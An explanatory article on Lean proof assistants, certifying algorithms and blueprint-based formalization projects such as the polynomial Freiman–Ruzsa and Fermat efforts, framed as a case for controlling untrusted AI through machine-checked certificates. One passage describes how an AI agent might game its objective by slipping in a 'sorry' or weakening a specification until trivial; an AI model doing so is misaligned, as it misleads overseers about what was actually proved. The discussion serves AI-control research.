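# Splitting major theorems into machine-checked lemmas: Lean blueprint projects as the best case for certified decomposition

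## Proof assistants, certificates and the idea of dividing work into checkable parts

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language strict enough for the program to check every step. Examples include Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and Mizar. Formalization is the translation of a theorem and its proof into such a language. In recent years, mathematicians have taken on the formalization of some very long proofs by splitting the theorem into small lemmas, which different people or AI systems prove separately. Lean checks the proof of each lemma and checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem.

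These projects also matter to AI safety researchers, because an AI system may be more capable than the people who use its work, and they may have no good grounds for trusting it. If they could split a valuable task into parts whose answers a simple program can check, they would need to trust the system much less. This should be easiest in mathematics.

### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 is a natural number, the word "seven" is a piece of text, and a function defined on numbers cannot take text as input. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, extends this to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and its proofs as the terms (expressions) of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. The lecture notes *A general introduction to type theory* trace the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and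 de Bruijn, and stress that it reduces "is this a proof?" to a question a machine can decide.

Here is a complete theorem, adapted from Lean's own textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. The symbol ∧ means "and".

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Read aloud, the first line is "Let p and q be any two propositions, and let h be a proof that p and q both hold. Then q and p both hold." The second line is the proof, "Take the right half of h, then the left half."

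To check it, Lean passes the theorem to its kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel works out the type of the term on the second line. Since h proves p ∧ q, its right half proves q and its left half proves p, so the pair proves q ∧ p. The kernel compares that with the statement on the first line, finds a match and accepts the theorem. Had the author written the two halves in the other order, the pair would prove p ∧ q and the check would fail, even though any reader can see that the two statements amount to the same thing. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write a kernel of their own, singles out this comparison as the step on which the correctness of a proof turns. (The match allows for calculation: 2 + 2 and 4 count as the same number.)

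Implication works the same way, and it allows a proof to be divided into parts. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that takes any proof of p and returns a proof of q. To get from p to r through a lemma q, one applies the function from p to q and then the one from q to r. The second function accepts any proof of q, so it does not depend on how the first produced one. Once Lean has accepted a lemma, later proofs cite it by name and rely only on its statement. Lean can check many proofs in parallel, as its textbook points out, because checking one does not require the details of another.

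Hardly anyone writes long proofs as raw terms. People use tactics, short commands that run programs, some of them elaborate, to search for the term. These programs don't have to be correct, because the kernel rejects faulty terms. Under the de Bruijn criterion, even a complicated search must produce a proof in a small core language, so a reader has to trust only the small program that checks it. For this check, an AI system that writes Lean is another search program, but the Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and recommends running them through several independent checkers.

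Almost every Lean project builds on Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and human reviewers go over what is added to it. In August 2026 it had 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from 770 contributors, and 60 reviewers (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*).

While a proof is unfinished, its author can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean gives a warning but lets other proofs use the statement. A theorem remains unproved as long as its own proof, or any result it depends on, contains `sorry`.

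An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a false one makes any theorem that depends on it unreliable. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual demonstrates this in two lines by declaring a falsehood as an axiom and deriving 2 = 5 from it. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two statements equal when each implies the other. Quotient soundness makes related objects equal once a mathematician has grouped objects by that relation. The axiom of choice picks an element from any nonempty collection. A single command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through its lemmas. Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom, so a forgotten `sorry` appears on the list.

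None of this shows whether a statement means what its author intended. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the right statement. If somebody defines "prime number" incorrectly, the kernel may accept all the theorems about primes even though none of them is actually about primes.

### Certificates

Finding a proof can take centuries, because someone has to find the right intermediate steps among endless useless ones, and no method guarantees success. Checking a proof in Lean requires no such search, because the kernel is given the complete proof term and goes through it piece by piece. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, part of a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, reports how long this takes for the whole of Mathlib, which is 112 million lines in exported form. Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes,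 and the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers, arrived in this form. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic posted a four-page note about a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof existed only as 17 million lines of Lean source code. The next day, the Lean community's blog announced "full confidence" in the result, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Nobody had to read all the code, which would have been impossible in a day, but people did have to check that it states the Riemann hypothesis, which is a far smaller job.

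Computer scientists call evidence of this kind a certificate. It is attached to an answer, and a simple, trusted procedure can check it, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that receives an input x and returns an answer y with a certificate w. A separate checker accepts only if w proves that y is correct for x.

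Their first example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. If the answer is yes, a certifying program also outputs the colouring. If the answer is no, it outputs a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way because the colours would have to alternate around it. The user can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it, or even knowing the theorem that every network without a colouring contains an odd loop.

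When a checker rejects a certificate, the answer may still be right and only the certificate faulty, so the user learns only not to rely on the answer. McConnell and colleagues also insist that a simple checker is not enough, because the user must be able to see why a valid certificate proves the answer correct. They knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010. They also proved that any program with a formal proof of correctness can be made to certify its answers in a weak sense. The construction is artificial, though. They describe inventing useful certificates as a developing art, and for many problems nobody has found one.

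### An AI system that must supply proofs

Researchers applied certificates to untrusted software long before people wanted them from AI. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that has to run a program from an unknown source. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy, and the system checks the proof before running the program. They called this proof-carrying code and tested it on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. Generating the proofs was harder than checking them, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was done only once per program.

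Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put an AI system in the place of the unknown programmer. People write the specification, with AI help. The system supplies software, or a recommended action, along with a proof that it meets the specification, and secure hardware does not run anything whose proof fails. Nobody has to understand the AI system or know whether its aims are good, because however intelligent it becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to remove the obstacle Necula and Lee ran into, by finding proofs too complex for people to find, and they call this approach the only path to guaranteed control of AI at or above the human level.

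Later work has made the proposal more concrete. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) adapts it to AI agents that act on someone's behalf. The agent submits an action with a certificate that the action complies with a fixed policy, and the verifier checks the certificate without repeating the agent's whole computation. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) has AI agents write all the code and proofs, and assumes that any agent may be mistaken or may game its objective. An agent could, for instance, slip in a `sorry` or weaken a specification until it is trivial. A proof checker can't catch a trivial specification, because the proof is valid, so a person must review each specification before it enters the system.

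That human step points to the main difficulty, which is that hardly anything people want from an AI system comes with a formal statement to prove. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which looks for safe ways to use AI systems as predictors, considers machine-checkable proofs and rejects them largely because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with narrower ones, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adds that a proof about an AI system's behaviour holds only relative to a world model, a formal description of the system's surroundings. Such proofs are often hard to produce even for fairly simple programs, and the paper allows for weaker guarantees,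 such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

If an AI system were restricted to pure mathematics, proving only theorems that people had chosen in advance, and a checker reported only a single yes or no, it would be about as safe as a powerful system can get. It would also be much less useful than it sounds, because in much research the hard part is working out which theorem would help, and people would still have to do that themselves.

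### Dividing the work

Most valuable projects, such as a new power grid or a new drug, are too big for anyone to certify in one step, even with a precise specification. People handle large projects by dividing them, and they can try to divide the checking as well. Certified decomposition means dividing a task into parts that each come with a certificate, so that the certificates together certify the whole.

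The last clause of that definition is demanding. A bridge can be unsafe even if every calculation for it is correct, because all of them may leave out the wind, so something has to certify that the parts together establish the whole. In Lean this takes no extra work in principle, because the proof of the final theorem is itself a term that cites the lemmas, and the kernel checks it like any other. Outside mathematics, a person usually has to judge whether the parts cover the whole.

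The residue is whatever matters to a project's value but lies outside every certificate. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) gives a clear example. Its system combines machine learning with Lean to analyse patents, and Lean certifies the computation. If the inputs describe the patents wrongly, the system reaches a wrong conclusion with a valid certificate. The certificate is still useful because it narrows down where an error can be, but how useful depends on how large the residue is and whether anyone is examining it.

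Certified decomposition is most likely to succeed with theorems. A famous theorem has an exact statement, Mathlib already contains many of the definitions, and Lean's kernel checks both the lemmas and their assembly into the full proof. Mathematicians plan the division in a document called a blueprint, and contributors then choose the pieces that suit them. Watkins (2025) says in *Proof assistants (part 2)* that nobody in one such project has to know how the entire proof works. This is useful when handing work to many people, or to AI systems that nobody fully trusts.

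If dividing a project into certified parts works anywhere, it should work in machine-checked mathematics. Mathematicians and AI companies have tried it on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a combinatorics problem proved in 2023, twice on Fermat's Last Theorem, and on the classification of finite simple groups. What happened, and how much of what made those projects worth doing did the certificates cover?

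## How a blueprint divides a theorem into lemmas

A blueprint is a plan of a proof, written for people, that divides the proof into small definitions and lemmas and links each one to its counterpart in Lean. A dependency graph has a node for each definition, lemma and theorem, and shows which ones rely on which others. Before Lean had tools for blueprints, Thomas Hales published a book-length one for Flyspeck, the formalization of a theorem about the densest way to pack spheres. The project offered cash bounties for 700 lemmas, and about ten people collected bounties.

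Large Lean projects commonly use leanblueprint, a program that Patrick Massot created in 2020 for a formal proof that a sphere can be turned inside out. *Coordinating large formalization projects* (Massot, 2025) lists 36 projects that use it. Authors don't need to know any Lean to write a blueprint. They write it in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, so they can paste in an existing paper and break it up gradually.

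### A blueprint for the square root of 2

The square root of 2 is irrational, meaning no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Mathlib already contains this theorem, but its proof is short enough to illustrate a whole blueprint.

Suppose √2 = m/n, where m and n have no common factor. Squaring gives m² = 2n², so m² is even, and therefore m is even. Write m = 2k. Then 4k² = 2n², so n² = 2k², and n is even too. This contradicts the assumption that m and n have no common factor.

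A blueprint could divide this into four nodes:

- `even_of_even_sq`: if m² is even, then m is even.
- `no_solution`: if m and n have no common factor, then m² ≠ 2n².
- `lowest_terms`: if √2 is not irrational, then some m and n with no common factor satisfy m² = 2n².
- `sqrt_two_irrational`: √2 is irrational.

The graph's three arrows run from `even_of_even_sq` to `no_solution`, from `no_solution` to the theorem, and from `lowest_terms` to the theorem. No arrow connects `lowest_terms` to the two lemmas about even numbers, so one person can work on fractions while another works on parity.

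Here is `no_solution` as it would appear in the blueprint's source:

```latex
\begin{lemma}
  \label{lem:no_solution}
  \lean{no_solution}
  \leanok
  If $m$ and $n$ have no common factor, then $m^2 \neq 2n^2$.
\end{lemma}

\begin{proof}
  \uses{lem:even_of_even_sq}
  Suppose $m^2 = 2n^2$. Then $m^2$ is even, so $m$ is even by
  Lemma~\ref{lem:even_of_even_sq}. Write $m = 2k$. Then
  $n^2 = 2k^2$, so $n$ is even by the same lemma, and 2 divides
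  both $m$ and $n$.
\end{proof}
```

`\label` names the node within the document, and `\lean` gives the name of the matching theorem in the Lean code. The author adds `\leanok` to a statement or proof once that part is in Lean. Here it appears in the statement but not in the proof, so only the statement is in Lean so far. `\uses` declares dependencies, which become arrows in the graph.

A `\uses` in the proof lists what the proof needs, while one in the statement lists what a reader needs to understand the statement, usually definitions. This statement needs no `\uses` because Mathlib already defines whole numbers and common factors.

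The leanblueprint program uses these marks to colour each node. The border shows the state of the statement, and the fill shows the state of the proof. The program's documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, gives the default colours.

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Orange border | The author considers the text not ready for Lean |
| Blue border | Someone can write the statement in Lean, because everything it mentions is there |
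| Green border | The statement is in Lean |
| Light blue fill | Someone can write the proof, because the statements it relies on are in Lean |
| Light green fill | The proof is in Lean |
| Dark green fill | The proof is in Lean, and so is everything it relies on |
| Dark green border | The node is already in Mathlib |

### Proving the theorem before its lemmas

The next step is to write all four statements in Lean, with `sorry` under each:

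```lean
import Mathlib

theorem even_of_even_sq (m : ℕ) (h : Even (m ^ 2)) : Even m := by
  sorry

theorem no_solution (m n : ℕ) (h : Nat.Coprime m n) :
    m ^ 2 ≠ 2 * n ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem lowest_terms (h : ¬ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2)) :
    ∃ m n : ℕ, Nat.Coprime m n ∧ m ^ 2 = 2 * n ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem sqrt_two_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  sorry
```

`Nat.Coprime m n` means that m and n have no common factor, ¬ means "not", and ∃ means "there exist". With the statements in place, every node has a green border and a light blue fill, and contributors can take them in any order. Someone could start with the theorem itself:

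```lean
theorem sqrt_two_irrational : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  by_contra h
  obtain ⟨m, n, hmn, heq⟩ := lowest_terms h
  exact no_solution m n hmn heq
```

To prove the theorem, suppose √2 is rational. Then `lowest_terms` gives m and n with no common factor such that m² = 2n², which `no_solution` rules out. This proof is complete, and the theorem's node turns light green while all three lemmas are still light blue. Lean warns about a `sorry` only where it appears directly, so it warns about the three lemmas but not the theorem. However, the theorem's list of axioms still includes `sorry`.

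Contributors often finish a node before its prerequisites, either because a prerequisite turns out to be harder than expected or because somebody formalizes the consequences of a big theorem before the theorem itself. This also lets them test whether the lemmas are strong enough before anyone spends months proving them.

Checking the theorem's proof doesn't test whether the lemmas are true. Suppose the planner had forgotten the condition in `no_solution` that m and n have no common factor. The lemma would then be false, since m = 0 and n = 0 satisfy m² = 2n². Lean would still accept the theorem's proof, with one argument fewer, and the theorem's node would still turn green. Someone would find the mistake only when they tried to prove the lemma and failed. Until the last `sorry` is gone, a green theorem shows only that the theorem follows if every lemma in the plan is true.

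### Declared and actual dependencies

A Lean project with a blueprint has two dependency graphs. People write the first as a plan, using `\uses` commands in the blueprint. The second is in the Lean code, where every finished proof refers to the results it actually uses. Lean's kernel checks those proofs but not the `\uses` commands.

Han (2023), in *CFP*, asked Lean users how to improve leanblueprint, and their replies showed how separate the two graphs were. The arrows and colours depended entirely on marks people made by hand. If a contributor wrote `\leanok` under a lemma that nobody had proved, its node still turned green. Johan Commelin, a mathematician who works on such projects, pointed out that the declared dependencies could contain cycles. Massot replied that the program didn't check for them but easily could.

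The documentation of version 0.0.18 still describes only one check, that every Lean name in the blueprint exists. A separate tool, Side-by-Side Blueprint's *dress-blueprint-action*, warns about cycles and disconnected parts of the graph, but it is still alpha software.

A cycle in the plan can waste a lot of work, but it can't produce a false theorem, because a Lean proof can cite only results that come before it. Terence Tao, who led the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, described a cruder kind of circularity in the same discussion: a contributor could import the file that states a lemma with `sorry` and then cite that statement as the proof. The list of axioms would still show the `sorry`, but a person glancing at the new proof might miss it.

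People sometimes leave arrows out on purpose. Tao removed some that led back to core definitions, such as entropy, because they cluttered the graph. Massot (2024, *blueprint changes*) partly fixed this by making the program hide redundant arrows. If C depends on B and B depends on A, the program no longer draws a separate arrow from A to C.

Massot has resisted having a program take the dependencies from the text's ordinary cross-references, because papers use definitions all the time without referring to them by number and also refer ahead to results that a proof doesn't need. In his experience, declaring dependencies by hand takes negligible work.

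### Reading the graph from the code

*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone et al., 2026) instead derives the plan's graph from the code wherever code exists. An author tags a theorem in the Lean file with `@[blueprint]` and writes the informal text next to it. LeanArchitect then examines every definition and result cited in the term that Lean has stored for the theorem. If a cited result is tagged, the program records a dependency and stops there; otherwise it continues into that result's own term. It treats the statement and the proof separately, then writes the `\uses` and `\leanok` commands from which leanblueprint draws the graph.

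For the finished proof of `sqrt_two_irrational`, with all four nodes tagged, the search would record `lowest_terms` and `no_solution`. It would stop at `no_solution`, so it would not reach `even_of_even_sq`. The same search looks for `sorry`. Since it stops at tagged lemmas, it would mark the theorem's proof as done even while both lemmas are unproved, as a careful person would. A `sorry` inside an untagged helper lemma would keep the theorem's proof from being marked as done, because the search goes through untagged results.

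An unfinished proof doesn't show which results it will depend on. If the proof of `no_solution` is just `sorry`, nothing in the code links it to `even_of_even_sq`. LeanArchitect therefore lets the author write `sorry_using [even_of_even_sq]` instead, to declare what the missing proof will need.

This gap is important because people need a plan most before the proofs exist. In *Is it possible to map dependencies of theorems?*, Abramov (2025) proposed generating the graph from code, and another Lean user raised this objection. With LeanArchitect, people still declare the dependencies of unfinished proofs, and the program replaces those declarations with the actual dependencies as the proofs are completed. When it converts an older project, it keeps the handwritten dependencies only where the code contains `sorry`, according to the package's documentation (Reservoir, *LeanArchitect*). Authors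 can also hide an arrow that the program has found, so even the derived graph may omit dependencies.

Zhu and colleagues tried the conversion on five existing projects, including the Imperial College formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and found mistakes in the handwritten graphs. The blueprint for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, contained a lemma that no proof used, because the contributors had used a related one instead. In a project on Brownian motion, a mathematical model of random movement, the graph showed a lemma as unused although a proof relied on it. Elsewhere, authors had failed to mark theorems that were already in Mathlib. The paper gives examples but no counts, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. None of the mistakes affected the correctness of a proof, but a wrong arrow can lead a contributor to work on something nobody needs.

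The derived graph has also exposed a much worse mistake. In January 2026 a project on the prime number theorem and related results became the first outside project to adopt LeanArchitect. While looking over its graph, Tao noticed that the final theorems on Erdős problem 392 weren't connected to the lemmas meant to support them, and that their AI-written proofs were suspiciously short. According to his explanation, quoted in Side-by-Side Blueprint, he had asked for a proof that n! can be split into at least n factors, but the actual problem asks for at most n. The version he asked for is trivial because n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. Lean had correctly accepted the proofs because they proved the theorems as stated.

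A handwritten graph would probably not have shown this, because its author would have declared the dependencies that the proof was supposed to have. But the clue appears only when the wrong statement is much easier to prove than the right one. If the wrong statement had still needed all the lemmas, the graph would have looked normal.

Tao pointed out in 2023 that `\leanok` on a statement records a person's opinion that the statement is satisfactory, since a draft can be valid Lean without being what anyone wants to prove. LeanArchitect automatically marks a statement as done once it contains no `sorry`, so the mark no longer indicates that anyone has judged the statement.

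leanprover's *Verso Blueprint* (2026), from the organisation that develops Lean, goes further and replaces the LaTeX document. Authors write the text in Verso, Lean's own document system, and can put Lean code directly beneath the paragraph it formalizes or link to code elsewhere. The program computes progress from that code, including any `sorry`, and produces a dependency graph and a summary page. A node can also carry an owner and a priority. Authors can still declare dependencies in the text with a `uses` command. Its developers list a version of the Fermat blueprint among their examples.

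Putting text and code in one file means contributors have to work in a format tied to Lean. Massot's slides list this as a drawback because it makes contributing harder for people who don't formalize, and they may understand the proof best.

### Choosing the pieces

With all these tools, whoever writes the plan chooses the nodes. Massot calls it crucial to have someone who cuts the project into pieces, states the results and reviews contributions.

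Degenne (2025), in *Writing the blueprint*, gives practical advice from the Brownian motion project. He assumes a reader who wants to formalize one lemma and hasn't read everything that comes before it. That reader needs small lemmas, so a single theorem in a textbook becomes many nodes, and each proof has to name every lemma it relies on. The plan also has to start from what Mathlib contains, because Mathlib lacks some material that textbooks assume and already has some that they cover at length.

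Smaller nodes are easier to hand out, but there are more statements to get right and more arrows to track. Degenne's project had many lemmas that followed at once from a definition. Nobody declared their use, so they appeared in the graph as if nothing depended on them. He proposed bundling such lemmas into one artificial node for each definition. This makes the graph easier to read but hides which of the bundled lemmas a later proof uses.

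A definition matters more than any single lemma because every later node that mentions it depends on it. Degenne advises wording definitions as Mathlib does. A probability textbook may say that a property holds outside a set of measure zero, where Mathlib uses "almost surely". Mathematicians treat the two as the same, but Mathlib's wording is closer to the code that contributors will have to write. A bad definition can make lemmas unprovable. When Zhu and colleagues tested LeanArchitect with AI systems, the last three lemmas could not be proved because the plan used the wrong notion of derivative.

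Choosing how general to make a lemma is also hard. Someone following the proof about √2 line by line might write the lemma "if m/n is √2 in lowest terms, then m is even". That covers the first half of the argument but is useless for the second, which has to show that n is even too. `even_of_even_sq` works for both halves because it applies to any whole number. It would not help with the square root of 3, which requires the more general fact that a prime number dividing m² also divides m. Whether to prove the general fact at the start depends on what later nodes will require, and the planner often doesn't know that yet.

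People therefore revise their plans as they go. The blog post *How to (actually) prove it* (kirancodes.me) animates the history of several blueprints. In a database of results from analytic number theory, many early statements changed before the project stabilized. The graph for Fermat's Last Theorem was in disconnected pieces for most of the history shown, which the post takes as a sign that the authors were still working out how to break down the proof. Massot says this project is too big for a single graph anyway.

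Changing a statement late can take a lot of work, because the proofs that cite it may break. But Lean rejects any that do at the next build, so contributors know which ones to repair.

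## How people proved the lemmas: the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project and the Imperial College Fermat project

The Liquid Tensor Experiment was the forerunner of today's shared Lean projects. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, wanted to convince himself that one of his proofs was correct, according to a review of a book about Lean in Computational Complexity (2026). The project took just over 18 months. *Formalising modern research mathematics in real time* (Mehta, 2023) reports that the volunteers formalized only about ten pages of lecture notes, but those pages relied on a huge amount of theory that Lean did not yet have.

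In Tao's online discussion *Welcome!* (2023), people who had done the work explained how they shared it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, said that the code always contained plenty of `sorry` placeholders. Each gave a volunteer a well-defined task to claim that didn't require understanding the whole argument. Adam Topaz added that they had done the same with definitions. They wrote `sorry` where a definition should go and stated a few lemmas about how the object should behave, and other people used those lemmas long before anyone had defined the object.

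### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

Terence Tao had started that discussion because he wanted to formalize a theorem he had just proved with Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners. Katalin Marton had conjectured the theorem, which most mathematicians know as the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

It concerns F₂ⁿ, the set of all strings of n zeros and ones. Addition works position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 110 + 011 = 101. For a set A of strings, |A| is the number of strings in A, and A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A, including a member added to itself.

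A subgroup is a nonempty set that contains the sum of any two of its members, so if A is a subgroup, A + A equals A. Most sets have far more sums than members. For example, the 101 strings of length 100 with at most one 1 have 5,051 different sums, about 50 times as many.

The theorem shows that a set with few sums must resemble a subgroup. Precisely, if A is nonempty and |A + A| ≤ K|A|, then at most 2K¹² cosets of some subgroup H cover A, and H is no larger than A (*The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, the project's home page). A coset is a copy of H shifted by adding one fixed string to every member.

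If A = {000, 100, 010}, then A + A = {000, 100, 010, 110}. A has three members and A + A has four, so K = 4/3. H can have at most three members, so we can choose H = {000, 100}, which covers the first two strings in A. Adding 010 to both members of H gives the coset {010, 110}, which covers the third. A is therefore covered by two cosets, within the theorem's limit of 63.

The bound is loose for such a small set, but it doesn't depend on n and is polynomial in K. Doubling K multiplies the bound by 4,096.

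The proof restates this in terms of Shannon entropy, which measures, in bits, how unpredictable a random quantity is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a random member of A has log₂|A| bits if all members are equally likely. Let X and X′ be two members of A chosen independently at random. Their sum lies in A + A, so its entropy is at most log₂|A + A|, which exceeds the entropy of X by at most log₂K. In the example, X has 1.58 bits and X + X′ has 1.97, so the increase is 0.39, within the bound of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42.

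If A is a subgroup, the increase is zero. The hard part of the proof shows that whenever the increase is small, X is close to a random member of some subgroup, where closeness is defined using entropy. About another page of argument turns this back into the statement about sets.

### Three weeks in 2023

On 13 November 2023, Tao invited Lean users to help formalize the paper. He was already confident the paper was correct, and said he mainly wanted to understand how formalization works, especially as a collaboration. Yaël Dillies had the project running within 48 hours. On 16 November, Tao (2023) reported in *Blueprint is starting!* that only one section of the paper was still missing from the blueprint.

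Tao added each lemma to the blueprint and put a stub for it in the Lean files, at first often just a name and a description. About three times a week he posted a list of outstanding tasks on Zulip, the chat service Lean users share, and people replied there to claim the tasks they wanted to work on. Nothing enforced these claims, and once two people did the same task.

Tao suggested starting near the end, with the page that derives the theorem from its entropy version, to practice the workflow. The derivation used only the statement of the entropy version, not its proof. It also used a known result, the Ruzsa covering lemma, which Tao offered as a first task until it turned out to be in Mathlib already.

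By 20 November the project looked about half done on the dependency graph. Dillies warned that counting nodes exaggerated the progress, because every little lemma about entropy had its own node. Tao replied that many of the later theorems needed little more than half a dozen of those lemmas and some basic algebra.

On 5 December, 22 days after the invitation, Lean accepted the theorem with no `sorry` left. The authors had not yet submitted their paper to a journal. Buzzard counts 25 contributors in *Lean in 2024*. Watkins puts the number at about thirty and says they included computer scientists and people who just enjoyed puzzles, as well as mathematicians.

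### Why entropy took so long

Tao predicted at the start that the hardest part would be the paper's appendix on entropy, though it contains mostly standard facts. One difficulty was deciding how generally to define entropy. The theorem needs only random variables with finitely many outcomes, defined on finite probability spaces. Bhavik Mehta had already formalized some of that case, but had not submitted it to Mathlib because he thought the library should define entropy for all probability spaces. The general version would be more useful to others but harder to write. The project soon moved towards it, and one observer later wondered how much easier the finite version would have been.

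Conditioning also caused trouble. The proof constantly uses a measure of how unpredictable X is once Y is known, which requires restricting to the cases where Y takes a particular value and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If that value has probability zero, rescaling means dividing by zero. Mathematicians can ignore such cases on paper because they don't affect the average, but in Lean somebody has to decide what the expression means. Tao proposed setting all the rescaled probabilities to zero.

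Other steps were so obvious that nobody would normally write them down. For instance, Lean needs a lemma to show that the entropy of the pair (X, Y) equals that of (Y, X). If three random quantities are independent, any two of them are too, but Tao was still struggling to prove this in Lean on 20 November because of how the code represented lists of quantities. Facts about independence kept delaying the project until its last days.

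Rémy Degenne had written more than 5,000 lines of code by the end. He thought none of them related to the main part of the paper, since all of them concerned the notions of entropy in the appendix. In his experience this is normal, and much of the effort in most projects goes into simple prerequisites that Mathlib lacks.

### What the contributors learned

When the project ended, Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He had spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people. He observed that many contributors had proved lemmas without necessarily understanding the whole proof, or even working in roughly the same field. In a Mastodon post, Tao called this "decoupling" and noted that a mathematician who understands the proof can also write the blueprint without mastering Lean, and a Lean expert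 can improve the code without knowing the subject.

Floris van Doorn, who wrote some of the formal proofs, gave much of the credit to the blueprint. It was detailed enough for an outsider to formalize a single lemma without knowing the context, and he stressed that such a text is not easy to write. The planning therefore depended heavily on one person who understood everything, even though the people proving the lemmas didn't need to.

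A server also automatically recompiled the project whenever someone proposed a change, so contributors could see whether they had broken anything. Without this check, Degenne said, a person could edit one file and not realize that ten others no longer worked. Tao sometimes used his administrator's rights to skip it, and broke the build several times.

The formalization found only very minor typos in the paper, which the authors had already gone over several times. The blueprint had more mistakes, such as missing technical conditions and wrong dependencies, all easy to fix. Mathematicians therefore learned little about the theorem's correctness that they didn't already believe.

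Several participants doubted that other projects could repeat its speed. Massot said that if Scholze or Tao launches a project, 15 people join at once, but that it doesn't work otherwise. He pointed out that at least 2,000 mathematics papers had appeared online during the same three weeks. Commelin worried about how the mathematical community would credit people for this work, and whether the work would help them get jobs.

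A blueprint isn't always necessary either. Mehta formalized a new result of more than 50 pages on Ramsey numbers, another subject in combinatorics, by himself and without one. He worked out each part of the proof as he came to it, and finished in about five months, or 22 weeks. Tao's project would have taken 75 weeks of work if all 25 contributors had worked full time for three weeks, which they surely didn't. The two proofs are too different for a close comparison, but dividing the work may shorten a project more than it reduces the total labour.

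### The second stage

The day after the project ended, Thomas Bloom proposed formalizing a related result about the integers. Its proof mostly uses the entropy lemmas that were already formalized. Someone had also posted an argument on Tao's blog that improves the exponent in the theorem from 12 to 11. For K = 2, this reduces the number of cosets from 8,192 to 4,096.

Tao thought each extension would take a matter of days at the same pace, but he was reluctant to assume that people would keep donating their time. Dillies and Paul Lezeau said they were willing. Dillies thought formalization was partly for publicity and partly for checking improvements as they come in. They settled on a slower, open-ended second stage, in which volunteers formalized the version with exponent 11. Jyun-Jie Liao has since published a proof with exponent 9, which needs only 1,024 cosets for K = 2.

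For extensions like these, a certified decomposition has a clear advantage over a single long proof, because someone who improves one part of the argument can keep every lemma the change doesn't affect.

### Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, there are no positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993 and completed it with Richard Taylor. Their papers run to about 150 pages, but they rely on so much earlier work that Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts the full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages.

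On the day Tao's project finished, Buzzard explained the difference between the two projects. A new paper in combinatorics may be "flying relatively close to the axioms", whereas one in algebraic number theory can depend on thousands of pages of older material. During the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao (2023) wrote that it was short enough for him to draft the blueprint before most of the Lean code was written, but that a larger project would need a group to write the blueprint alongside the code.

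Buzzard's project has about £1 million from the EPSRC, a British public funder of research. The grant runs from October 2024 to September 2029, according to Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. Taylor planned the route in discussions with Buzzard. It is a modern variant of the 1990s proof and uses later ideas of Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger and others. Buzzard chose it because he also wanted Lean to have the more general and powerful results that number theorists now use.

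When he applied for the grant in 2023, a typical formalization covered at most a few hundred pages, so he promised to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s rather than prove it completely. This is roughly equivalent to formalizing the papers by Wiles and Taylor but not their references.

On his first day of full-time work, Buzzard (2024) announced in *Outstanding Tasks, V5* that he would divide the work into small "projects", each a chunk of the proof that was ready to formalize, and list the tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first was a theorem from a standard algebra textbook. A month later, in *November update*, Buzzard (2024) reported that he couldn't offer every task to whoever wanted it, because some people were contributing as part of an undergraduate or doctoral degree. Earlier projects had not had this complication.

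### Proving a theorem from assumed theorems

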